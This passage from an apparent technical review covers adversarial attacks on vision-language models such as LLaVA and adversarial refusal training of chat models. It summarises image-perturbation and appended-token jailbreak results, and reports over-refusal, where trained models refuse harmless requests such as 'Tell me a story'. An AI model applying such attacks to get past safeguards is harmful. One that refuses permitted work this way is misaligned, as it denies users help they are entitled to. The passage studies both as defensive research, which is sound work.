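3. The language model, Vicuna-7B, takes these vectors together with the user's question and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Developers train LLaVA in two stages. The first trains only the projection layer, on images with text. The second, instruction tuning, trains the projection layer and the language model on questions and instructions about images. The encoder normally stays frozen in both. For an image x, a question p and a correct answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, both stages minimise

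$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x,p)$$

An attacker perturbs the image to raise this loss, which makes the correct answer less likely. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a text and perturbs the image to make that text more likely.

These vectors are the language model's only information about the image. It cannot recover a detail that the encoder dropped, and a perturbation can change the answer only by changing the vectors. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared the projected vectors of clean images with those of attacked images. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.53 with the ordinary CLIP encoder and about 0.95 in the most robust version of LLaVA.

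Attacks that transfer between models also suggest that the vulnerability lies in the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images to fool OpenFlamingo, which has the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model. The same images reduced LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO captions from 115.5 to 25.5. (CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches those that people wrote for the image, and it can exceed 100.) Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite test in *Robust-LLaVA*, with the same language model and a different encoder. They perturbed images to fool a LLaVA with an unrelated, robust encoder. These images lowered the ordinary LLaVA's score only from 126.5 to 122.9, although a direct attack of the same size lowers it to almost zero.

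### Three ways to make LLaVA robust

Replacing the encoder of a trained LLaVA with a TeCoA or FARE version takes the least compute, since nothing else is retrained. A developer can also train LLaVA in the usual way with an adversarially pre-trained encoder, as Wang, Xie and colleagues did with ΔCLIP to make ΔLLaVA. Their Δ²LLaVA adds a further defence by also adversarially perturbing the images during instruction tuning.

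The table gives the results for all three. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions that require reading text in the image. The attack first runs 100 steps of APGD, the PGD variant from AutoAttack, at low numerical precision. It then runs again at higher precision on the images that still get good answers. The attacked scores come from 500 images per dataset.

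| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 42.7% | 29.8% |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 31.1% |
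| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 38.2% | 32.4% |

Both fine-tuned encoders lose the most on TextVQA, where TeCoA keeps 53% of the ordinary model's clean accuracy and FARE keeps 71%. On VQAv2 they keep 86% and 93%. A robust encoder may drop the thin strokes that make up letters, and ImageNet's class labels rarely depend on them. The loss on VQAv2 may also be smaller because a language model can often answer its questions without the image.

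FARE has higher clean scores than TeCoA on all three datasets, as expected, since it keeps the vectors close to those the projection layer learned to use. Under attack, it scores higher only on captions. Schlarmann and colleagues found the same order of clean scores in OpenFlamingo, where the average over four datasets was 53.0 with ordinary CLIP, 47.5 with FARE and 41.9 with TeCoA.

Newer fine-tuning methods have improved on these results only slightly. The method in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) beats FARE by 1.8 points on captioning and 1.4 points on question answering under attacks of 8/255.

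### The clean cost of an adversarially pre-trained encoder

ΔLLaVA does slightly worse than ordinary LLaVA at answering questions about clean images when both use encoders that take 336-pixel images. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, it scored 75.9% on VQAv2 and 45.1% on TextVQA, against 76.6% and 46.1% for a LLaVA with OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder. It was also slightly worse on the other five benchmarks. ΔLLaVA did beat a LLaVA with a 224-pixel encoder, by 3.3 points on VQAv2 and 5.7 on TextVQA, but that encoder supplies 256 vectors, while ΔLLaVA's encoder, ΔCLIP, supplies 576.

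The two sets of tests differ slightly in procedure, but FARE's scores changed by less than 1.5 points between them. The ordinary model's scores rose by 5.1 points on VQAv2 and 9.1 on TextVQA, so most of ΔLLaVA's apparent advantage came from image size. As with ΔCLIP itself, the larger encoder may hide part of the loss in clean performance.

### Robust-LLaVA and the choice of encoder

*Robust-LLaVA* criticises constrained fine-tuning on two grounds. First, methods such as FARE restrict adversarial training to preserve CLIP's features (FARE uses two epochs), which limits how robust the encoder can become. Second, an encoder that resists perturbations may still give the language model poorer features. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues therefore looked for encoders that had become robust through large-scale training, and trained LLaVA with them so that the language model could adapt.

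The candidates were image classifiers with no text encoder. To find out which would suit a language model, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues fitted a single matrix that converts a robust encoder's vector for an image into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same image. They fitted it on part of ImageNet by minimising the average squared distance between the two vectors. They then used CLIP's text encoder to classify attacked images from six datasets. If such a simple conversion works, the robust encoder must already contain much of the information that CLIP's text vectors describe. AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-g encoders reached between 40% and 85% robust accuracy, while a ViT-B and a ResNet-101 trained adversarially on ImageNet alone stayed below 60% on every dataset. The attack was weak (PGD-10 at 1/255), so the test is better for ranking encoders than for measuring their robustness.

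They then trained LLaVA around the two AdvXL encoders. The attacks in the next table are similar to those of Wang, Xie and colleagues.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 75.7% | 0.5% | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 66.6% | 28.9% | 33.4% | 9.7% |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 108.4 | 73.6 | 66.4% | 48.8% | 25.1% | 15.9% |
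| AdvXL ViT-g | 110.4 | 76.6 | 68.0% | 49.3% | 24.3% | 14.5% |

LLaVA with the ViT-g had more than twice FARE's caption score under attack, but its clean scores were 6.9 points lower on COCO and 9.1 points lower on TextVQA. *Robust-LLaVA* describes the model's clean performance as comparable to FARE's, which is fair for VQAv2 but not for TextVQA, where the model has to read text in images.

### What a final stage on ImageNet removes

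The AdvXL encoders in *Robust-LLaVA* were adversarially trained on ImageNet's class labels in a final stage, after a web-scale image–text stage. Malik, Naseer and Khan compared them with versions that had only the web-scale stage. In LLaVA, leaving out the ImageNet stage raised the ViT-H's score on clean COCO captions from 106.3 to 122.7 and its TextVQA score from 21.0% to 42.3%. It also improved robustness, raising the COCO score under their strongest attack at 8/255 from 43.9 to 57.2. Ordinary CLIP scores 42.9% on TextVQA, close to the web-scale encoder, so most of *Robust-LLaVA*'s loss on text probably came from the ImageNet stage.

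Training an encoder on class labels can cause this damage even without adversarial examples. *Robust-LLaVA* reports results for an ordinary ViT-L trained on ImageNet-21K and then ImageNet, which scored 106.5 on COCO but only 11.2% on TextVQA.

Malik, Naseer and Khan also made the most closely matched comparison so far between fine-tuning and pre-training. They used ViT-L encoders and 336-pixel images throughout, and retrained FARE at that size. The table shows averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with attacks of 8/255. The models in the last two rows also received adversarial instruction tuning.

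| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pre-trained | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| CLIP, adversarial instruction tuning | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially pre-trained, adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

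The adversarially pre-trained encoder beats FARE on every measure here, and image size and encoder size cannot explain the difference. On clean images, it still scores 4.2 points lower than CLIP on captioning and 2.6 points lower on question answering. Some of that gap may come from the training data, because the encoder and CLIP learned from different web images.

Malik, Naseer and Khan conclude that training on images with text, not scale alone, makes a robust encoder useful to a language model. The damage from the ImageNet stage supports this conclusion. Their other evidence is weaker, because the encoders they tested that were trained without text were also trained on far fewer images. Testing a large encoder adversarially trained on a billion images without captions would separate the effect of text from that of scale.

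### Combined encoders and damaged images

Giving LLaVA both an accurate encoder and a robust one can preserve clean performance, but it loses much of the robustness. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues combined ordinary CLIP with their robust ViT-g and obtained a clean COCO score of 125.9, almost equal to that of CLIP alone. Under a single APGD attack at 4/255, the pair scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the ViT-g alone. The language model had learned to use vectors from both encoders, so an attacker needed to corrupt only CLIP's. Replacing CLIP with FARE raised the pair's score under attack to 64.8, still well below that of the ViT-g alone.

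Fog and low contrast are a problem for LLaVA, as they were for adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues measured how much the COCO score fell between the mildest and most severe levels of each corruption.

| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL ViT-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 57% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 28% |
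| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 2% |

Large-scale adversarial training made the model less sensitive to noise and compression than ordinary CLIP, and reduced the damage from fog compared with FARE. It did not help with low contrast, where the score fell almost to zero at the most severe level. This fits the idea that a robust encoder ignores faint differences, which more data would not necessarily change.

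### Attacking images during instruction tuning

Adversarial instruction tuning uses the same loss as ordinary instruction tuning, but first perturbs each image to make the correct answer less likely. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained two versions of Δ²LLaVA this way, one with PGD-3 at 4/255 and the other with PGD-5 at 8/255. They used LoRA to reduce the resources needed for training, and trained the encoder at a twentieth of the main learning rate.

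Training at 4/255 raised ΔLLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy under attacks of the same size from 59.6% to 64.9% and lowered its clean accuracy by only one point. Training at 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attacks of 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 74.8% to 69.5%. The clean COCO score fell from 120.1 to 108.6, close to the 106.8 of LLaVA with FARE. For captions under the weaker attack of 4/255, the version trained at 8/255 was even less robust than ΔLLaVA, scoring 95.4 against 100.1. The trade-off therefore reappears at this stage despite the robust encoder, and the perturbation size used in training controls it much as it does for a small classifier.

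The method fails without a robust encoder. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP and got "a completely crashed model", for which they give no scores. When Malik, Naseer and Khan also tried it without a robust encoder, the captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, the question-answering score on clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and both scores under attack were zero.

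A likely reason is that the attack changes a fragile encoder's vectors so much that they no longer describe the image. The easiest way for the language model to lower its training loss is then to rely less on the image and more on which answers are common. Mądry and colleagues' small networks, which gave every image the same label under adversarial training, failed in a similar way. Neither group has tested this explanation.

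The groups differ on whether to keep training the encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that updating it during adversarial instruction tuning reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean scores rose slightly. They recommend leaving it frozen. Wang, Xie and colleagues updated theirs and still gained robustness, perhaps because their learning rate was so low. Attacking images in the first training stage as well brought no clear benefit. Under attack, the caption score fell from 43.5 to 42.0 and the question-answering score rose from 30.2% to 30.7%.

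### Hallucinated objects

A multimodal model hallucinates when it describes something not in the image. The POPE benchmark tests for this with yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is present. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. If half the named objects are present, a model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7.

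In Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests, ordinary LLaVA scored 85.9, LLaVA with FARE 77.8 and LLaVA with TeCoA 75.0. ΔLLaVA scored 84.8, and the two versions of Δ²LLaVA, in order of training budget, scored 84.2 and 83.0. Among other explanations, they suggest that the fine-tuned encoders miss objects because they take smaller images. Image size cannot be the main cause, since Malik, Naseer and Khan's 336-pixel version of FARE scored 77.1, no better than the version that takes smaller images.

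Whether adversarial instruction tuning affects hallucination is uncertain. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that it slightly lowered the POPE score, but Malik, Naseer and Khan found that it raised the score from 83.4 to 84.8.

### When an attack fails because the answer ignores the image

A targeted attack usually counts as successful only if the model outputs the attacker's exact text, such as a false warning about vaccines or a link to a website. A model that described every image as a street would therefore have an attack success rate of zero, even though it would be useless.

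In Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests, no targeted attack at 4/255 succeeded against a model with a robust encoder, but caption scores under the same attacks were 65.2 with TeCoA, 80.4 with FARE and 121.1 for ΔLLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues print examples of the errors that lower scores reflect. Under attack, LLaVA with TeCoA described a horse in the snow as a black dog and a yellow train as a bus at a gas station.

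At 16/255, the success rate alone would favour TeCoA over ΔLLaVA.

| Model | Attack success, 16/255 | Caption score, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 26.7% | 21.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 65.0% | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 55.0% | 18.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 20.0% | 41.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 3.3% | 37.0 |

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that TeCoA resists these attacks because its LLaVA uses the image less. The caption scores partly support this. A successful attack leaves a caption score near zero, so the captions from failed attacks must average about 30 for TeCoA and 41 for ΔLLaVA. But each attack success rate comes from only 60 attacks, and TeCoA's overall caption score is not lower than ΔLLaVA's at this budget. The results for Δ²LLaVA are easier to interpret, because it has both a low attack success rate and the best captions.

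Jailbreaks, which aim to make the model comply with harmful requests, also need a baseline, because the model complies with some of these requests even when the image is unperturbed. With its ordinary encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of Schlarmann and colleagues' 40 harmful prompts when the image was unperturbed and 24 when it was perturbed at 16/255. The same perturbation left the count at 14 with the robust encoder TeCoA and raised it from 13 to 15 with FARE, another robust encoder. A robust encoder can therefore remove the extra help that an attacker gets from perturbing the image, but it does not make the language model refuse harmful text.

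### Tests on newer models

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) repeated the earlier findings most thoroughly, but all three also worked on *Robust-LLaVA*, and they again used LLaVA-1.5-7B for most tests. They also tried the adversarially pre-trained encoder in OpenFlamingo-7B, where it beat both CLIP and FARE on the average of clean and attacked scores.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a much newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which does not use CLIP's image encoder. Without a defence, its robust accuracy fell to 28.7% on captioning and 37.9% on question answering, so newer encoders remain vulnerable. The paper's defence, a light adaptation based on about 2,000 adversarial examples, raised these figures to 76.7% and 73.8% with no reported loss of clean performance. The experiment does not test adversarial pre-training, and the undefended model kept far more of its accuracy under attack than LLaVA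 did. The result would be more convincing if the defence also held against the stronger attacks used on LLaVA.

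## Adversarial training of language models and its cost in usefulness

An attacker can add, replace or rephrase the words of a prompt but cannot change a word by a barely perceptible amount. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, and finding the most damaging sequence means trying a great many combinations. The model's first layer converts each token into a continuous vector, called its embedding, and later layers compute further vectors, called activations. Adversarial training can perturb the words, the embeddings or the activations. PGD works on embeddings and activations much as it does on pixels. Perturbing them takes far less computation than searching for words, but the perturbed vectors usually match no text that anyone could type.

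Clean accuracy means the same for text classifiers as for image classifiers, but chat models are different because most requests have no single right answer. Developers train chat models adversarially so that they still refuse harmful requests that an attacker has disguised or added text to. This training can lower scores on ordinary tasks or cause over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign.

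### Text classifiers that kept their accuracy

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adversarially trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, built from the Pythia family of language models, and some from the newer Qwen2.5 family. The tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and choosing the less harmful of two conversations. Each classifier first had ordinary training on 20,000 examples. Every adversarial round then had three steps:

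1. Attack 200 training examples by appending ten tokens, chosen by a gradient-guided search, and add the results to a growing pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean training set, with at most 800 from the pool.
3. Train the classifier on them and save a copy.

The largest models had five rounds of adversarial training and the smallest had 60, which kept the total computation similar. With an attack that appends random tokens and needs less computation, the smallest had 250. On several tasks, the share of correctly classified examples that an attack could flip fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Howe and colleagues report that accuracy on unattacked data "usually stays constant or improves".

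Size alone did not reliably make a classifier robust. Attacks changed the smallest Pythia model's classification of almost every film review and the largest model's classification of fewer than 20%, but on spam a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but more computation. At every size tested, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could restore the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually overtake attackers, but only if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

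### Why a narrow task may hide the cost

The attack in these experiments leaves the original text intact and adds ten adversarial tokens at the end. A classifier can learn to ignore them without losing any information it needs, much as rounding removes the attack in Nakkiran's first example. An image attacker, by contrast, can change every pixel that carries information. The defence the classifiers learned seems to depend on the position of the attack. When Howe and colleagues put the adversarial tokens at the start of the prompt, models of all sizes failed to resist them reliably.

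The clean test also covered only the task used for training. TeCoA gained accuracy on ImageNet but lost much of CLIP's accuracy on other tasks, and a spam filter could lose other abilities in the same way without anyone noticing. Every round included clean examples, so some of the improvement may come from additional ordinary training. The comparison has no control classifier given the same rounds without attacks, which would settle this. The clean tests would also miss small losses, because each used only 500 examples, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point at 95% accuracy.

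### Training a chat model to refuse

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the attack from words to embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses harmful prompts x, each with a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, along with ordinary conversations, in which a prompt u has a good answer v. The loss is

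$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{\log p(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}-\underbrace{\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{\log p(v\mid u)}_{\text{utility}}\big]$$

where δ is a perturbation of the prompt's embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely. The first term rewards refusing, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third preserves ordinary behaviour. An earlier method, R2D2, used a similar loss but searched for adversarial tokens. Its developers had found that without the utility term, the model could learn to refuse everything. One attack in R2D2 takes 2,570 passes through the model, compared with 20 in CAT.

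The away term can be optimised indefinitely, since the probability of the harmful answer can always go lower. Xhonneux and colleagues found that optimising it too far made models stop answering benign requests, so they limited how much both adversarial terms could contribute. They also used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

Their second method, CAPO, replaces the ordinary conversations with a comparison to the original model, p₀:

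$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p(y\mid x+\delta)}{p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}-\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

Here h measures how much more the new model favours refusal over the harmful answer than the original did without an attack. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which makes the odds of refusal about 7.4 times as high as before. Exceeding the target raises the loss, so training does not push the model to become ever more certain of refusing.

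The table shows some of the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench rates answers to open-ended questions out of ten. The 40 harmless requests are simple, such as "Tell me how to kill a linux process", and are in the same style as the harmful training prompts. The last two columns give the success rates of attacks that append tokens to the prompt and attacks that rewrite it.

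| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Added tokens | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
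| Zephyr-7B, original | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

R2D2 scores higher on MMLU than the original Zephyr, yet it refuses more than half of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks text as a conversation. Standard MMLU tests omit the template, so a model that refuses mainly in conversation can still score well. When the researchers added it, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and the original refused none.

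The R2D2 model also refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful prompts in its training data were mostly commands, and it had evidently learned to treat commands as a sign of harm. This resembles the image classifiers that relied on an object's background.

A version of CAPO without attacks serves as an approximate clean control. It did not make either tested model noticeably more robust. It lowered Phi-3-Mini's MMLU score by 4.1 points, more than the 2.2 points lost with attacks, so the attacks do not explain that loss. For the small model Gemma-2B, training without attacks raised scores on two sets of science questions by 9.4 and 10.7 points, while training with attacks lowered them by 2.6 and 4.4. The attacks therefore lowered Gemma's scores by 12 to 15 points relative to the control, a much larger drop than the one measured against the original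 model.

### Perturbing the model's activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the attack to activations at several layers. They expected these activations to represent a request's meaning more abstractly than embeddings do, so that training on them would remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly. PGD changes only the prompt's activations, within an ℓ2 budget at each layer, to make a harmful answer more likely. The model then learns to refuse despite the change.

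Sheshadri and colleagues preserved Llama-2's ordinary behaviour, as far as they could, by alternating adversarial training with ordinary training on harmless conversations. For Llama-3, they instead penalised the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions on such conversations, and this method generally worked better.

The comparison for Llama-3-8B also includes a control model given refusal training without attacks. The control scored 63.9% on MMLU, almost the same as the original model's 63.8%, while the model given latent adversarial training scored slightly lower, at 61.3%. Attacks that append tokens succeeded 0.9% of the time against the adversarially trained model, compared with 3.9% for the control and 19.7% for the original. The adversarially trained model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

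### Over-refusal in later tests

The loss of usefulness was much larger on harder requests. *MixAT* (2025) tested the released latent-trained Llama-3 model on XSTest, whose 250 harmless requests are designed to detect over-refusal. The model answered 63.6% of them, compared with 98.0% for the original. The CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5% of the 40 simple requests used by Xhonneux and colleagues but only 50.8% of XSTest. The loss in the first measurements was therefore small partly because the requests were easy.

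*MixAT* also introduces its own method, which rewrites about half of the harmful prompts to make them persuasive and then perturbs the embeddings. The next table compares this method with retrained versions of CAT and with other models. The last column gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded.

| Model and training | MMLU | XSTest answered | At least one attack succeeded |
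|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 56.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 56.1% | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 54.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 55.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 60.8% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 58.0% | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent, released | 58.3% | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 59.1% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 81.1% | 98.8% | 100% |
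| Qwen2.5-32B, CAT | 79.7% | 42.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT | 80.7% | 47.2% | 7.5% |

Adversarial training lowered MMLU scores by less than three points in every row, but the share of harmless requests answered fell by 25 to 65 points. This drop did not shrink with model size. After CAT, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model refused more than half of the harmless requests, and attacks still succeeded on 82.5% of the harmful ones.

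MixAT improves on CAT in both robustness and compliance on Zephyr and Qwen2.5-32B. On Llama-3 it is more robust than the latent-trained model but answers far fewer harmless requests, so it trades usefulness for robustness rather than improving both. The trade-off also appears within a single model. Increasing the multiplier on the weight changes learned by LoRA from 0 to 1.5 made Zephyr steadily more robust, but above 1 the model lost much of its usefulness because it refused too many harmless requests.

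Adversarial training can also worsen a model's answers to ordinary instructions. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied CAT to six chat models and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to those of an older reference model.

| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | Added-token attacks, CAT | Added-token attacks, ER-CAT |
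|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

The two models that stayed most useful after CAT, Qwen2.5 and Llama-2, also remained the easiest to attack. Win rates do not distinguish refusals from poor answers, so the table cannot show how much of the loss comes from over-refusal.

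Fu and Wang proposed ER-CAT as a repair, based on their analysis of a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples. They proved an upper limit on this model's error under input attacks. The limit falls as training allows larger perturbations to the embeddings, which may explain why perturbing embeddings helps against attacks made of words. The limit also depends on how unevenly the embedding matrix stretches different directions, so ER-CAT penalises that unevenness. ER-CAT raised the win rate for Vicuna and Mistral but lowered it for the other four models. The two gains are hard to attribute to the penalty, because Fu and Wang also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1.

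The measured loss of usefulness depends on the test. According to *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), an ordinary Llama-3-8B refuses 5.2% of harmless requests in XSTest but 67.2% in OR-Bench. Training on the test requests can also make over-refusal look rarer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that released models with a different defence, circuit breakers, had XSTest in their training data. When XSTest was removed from that data, compliance fell slightly for the Llama version and drastically for the Mistral version.

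Recent work measures over-refusal more often. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) evaluates robustness, over-refusal and general usefulness separately. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also combines over-refusal and usefulness into one score by subtracting the over-refusal rate from average benchmark accuracy. A model with 70% accuracy and 30% over-refusal therefore gets the same score as one with 50% accuracy and 10% over-refusal, even though the first refuses more often and the second is less accurate.

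### Why ordinary conversations do not protect borderline requests

Over-refusal occurs mostly when harmless requests resemble harmful ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that wrongly refused requests lie between malicious and benign ones in the model's internal representations. *CHASE* (2026), which trains a model against attacks that another model discovers by reinforcement learning, found that over-refusals cluster in fiction, role-play and games, which attackers often use as framings too. *CHASE* treats this as a sign that the defence works, but the model is still less useful to a novelist whose harmless request it refuses.

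In principle, a model need not refuse these requests. Xhonneux and colleagues limited the perturbations to Mistral's embeddings to about 5% of a typical embedding's length, which would rarely turn one word into another. A harmless prompt therefore usually lies outside the region where the model is trained to refuse, and the model refuses it because it has generalised too broadly. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, attacked inputs from one class look exactly like clean inputs from the other.

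The terms that preserve ordinary behaviour do too little to correct this. They resemble the output and feature penalties for CLIP, but they apply to different inputs from the attacks. An attacked photograph of a dog has the same correct label as the clean original, so FARE can use the clean image's vector as the target for the attacked one. In chat training, the attacks apply to harmful prompts, while the utility or KL term applies to ordinary conversations. If few of those conversations sound dangerous, the term does little to train the model to answer borderline requests. CAPO is closer to FARE because it compares the attacked model with the original model's response to the unattacked prompt, but it does so only on harmful prompts.

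A KL penalty on harmless conversations avoids PMG-AFT's problem of learning from the original model's wrong answers to attacked inputs, but it can still limit robustness. When *MixAT* retrained latent adversarial training on Zephyr, the version with the KL penalty answered 93.2% of XSTest, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. Alternating with ordinary training instead reduced the attack success rate to 52.5%, but XSTest compliance fell to 38.4% and MMLU to 22.9%, about the level of guessing. Latent adversarial training was hard to tune in these experiments, so better settings might improve both versions.

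All of these chat methods start from a finished model, as TeCoA and FARE do, so the experiments provide no text counterpart to ΔCLIP, which was trained adversarially from the start.
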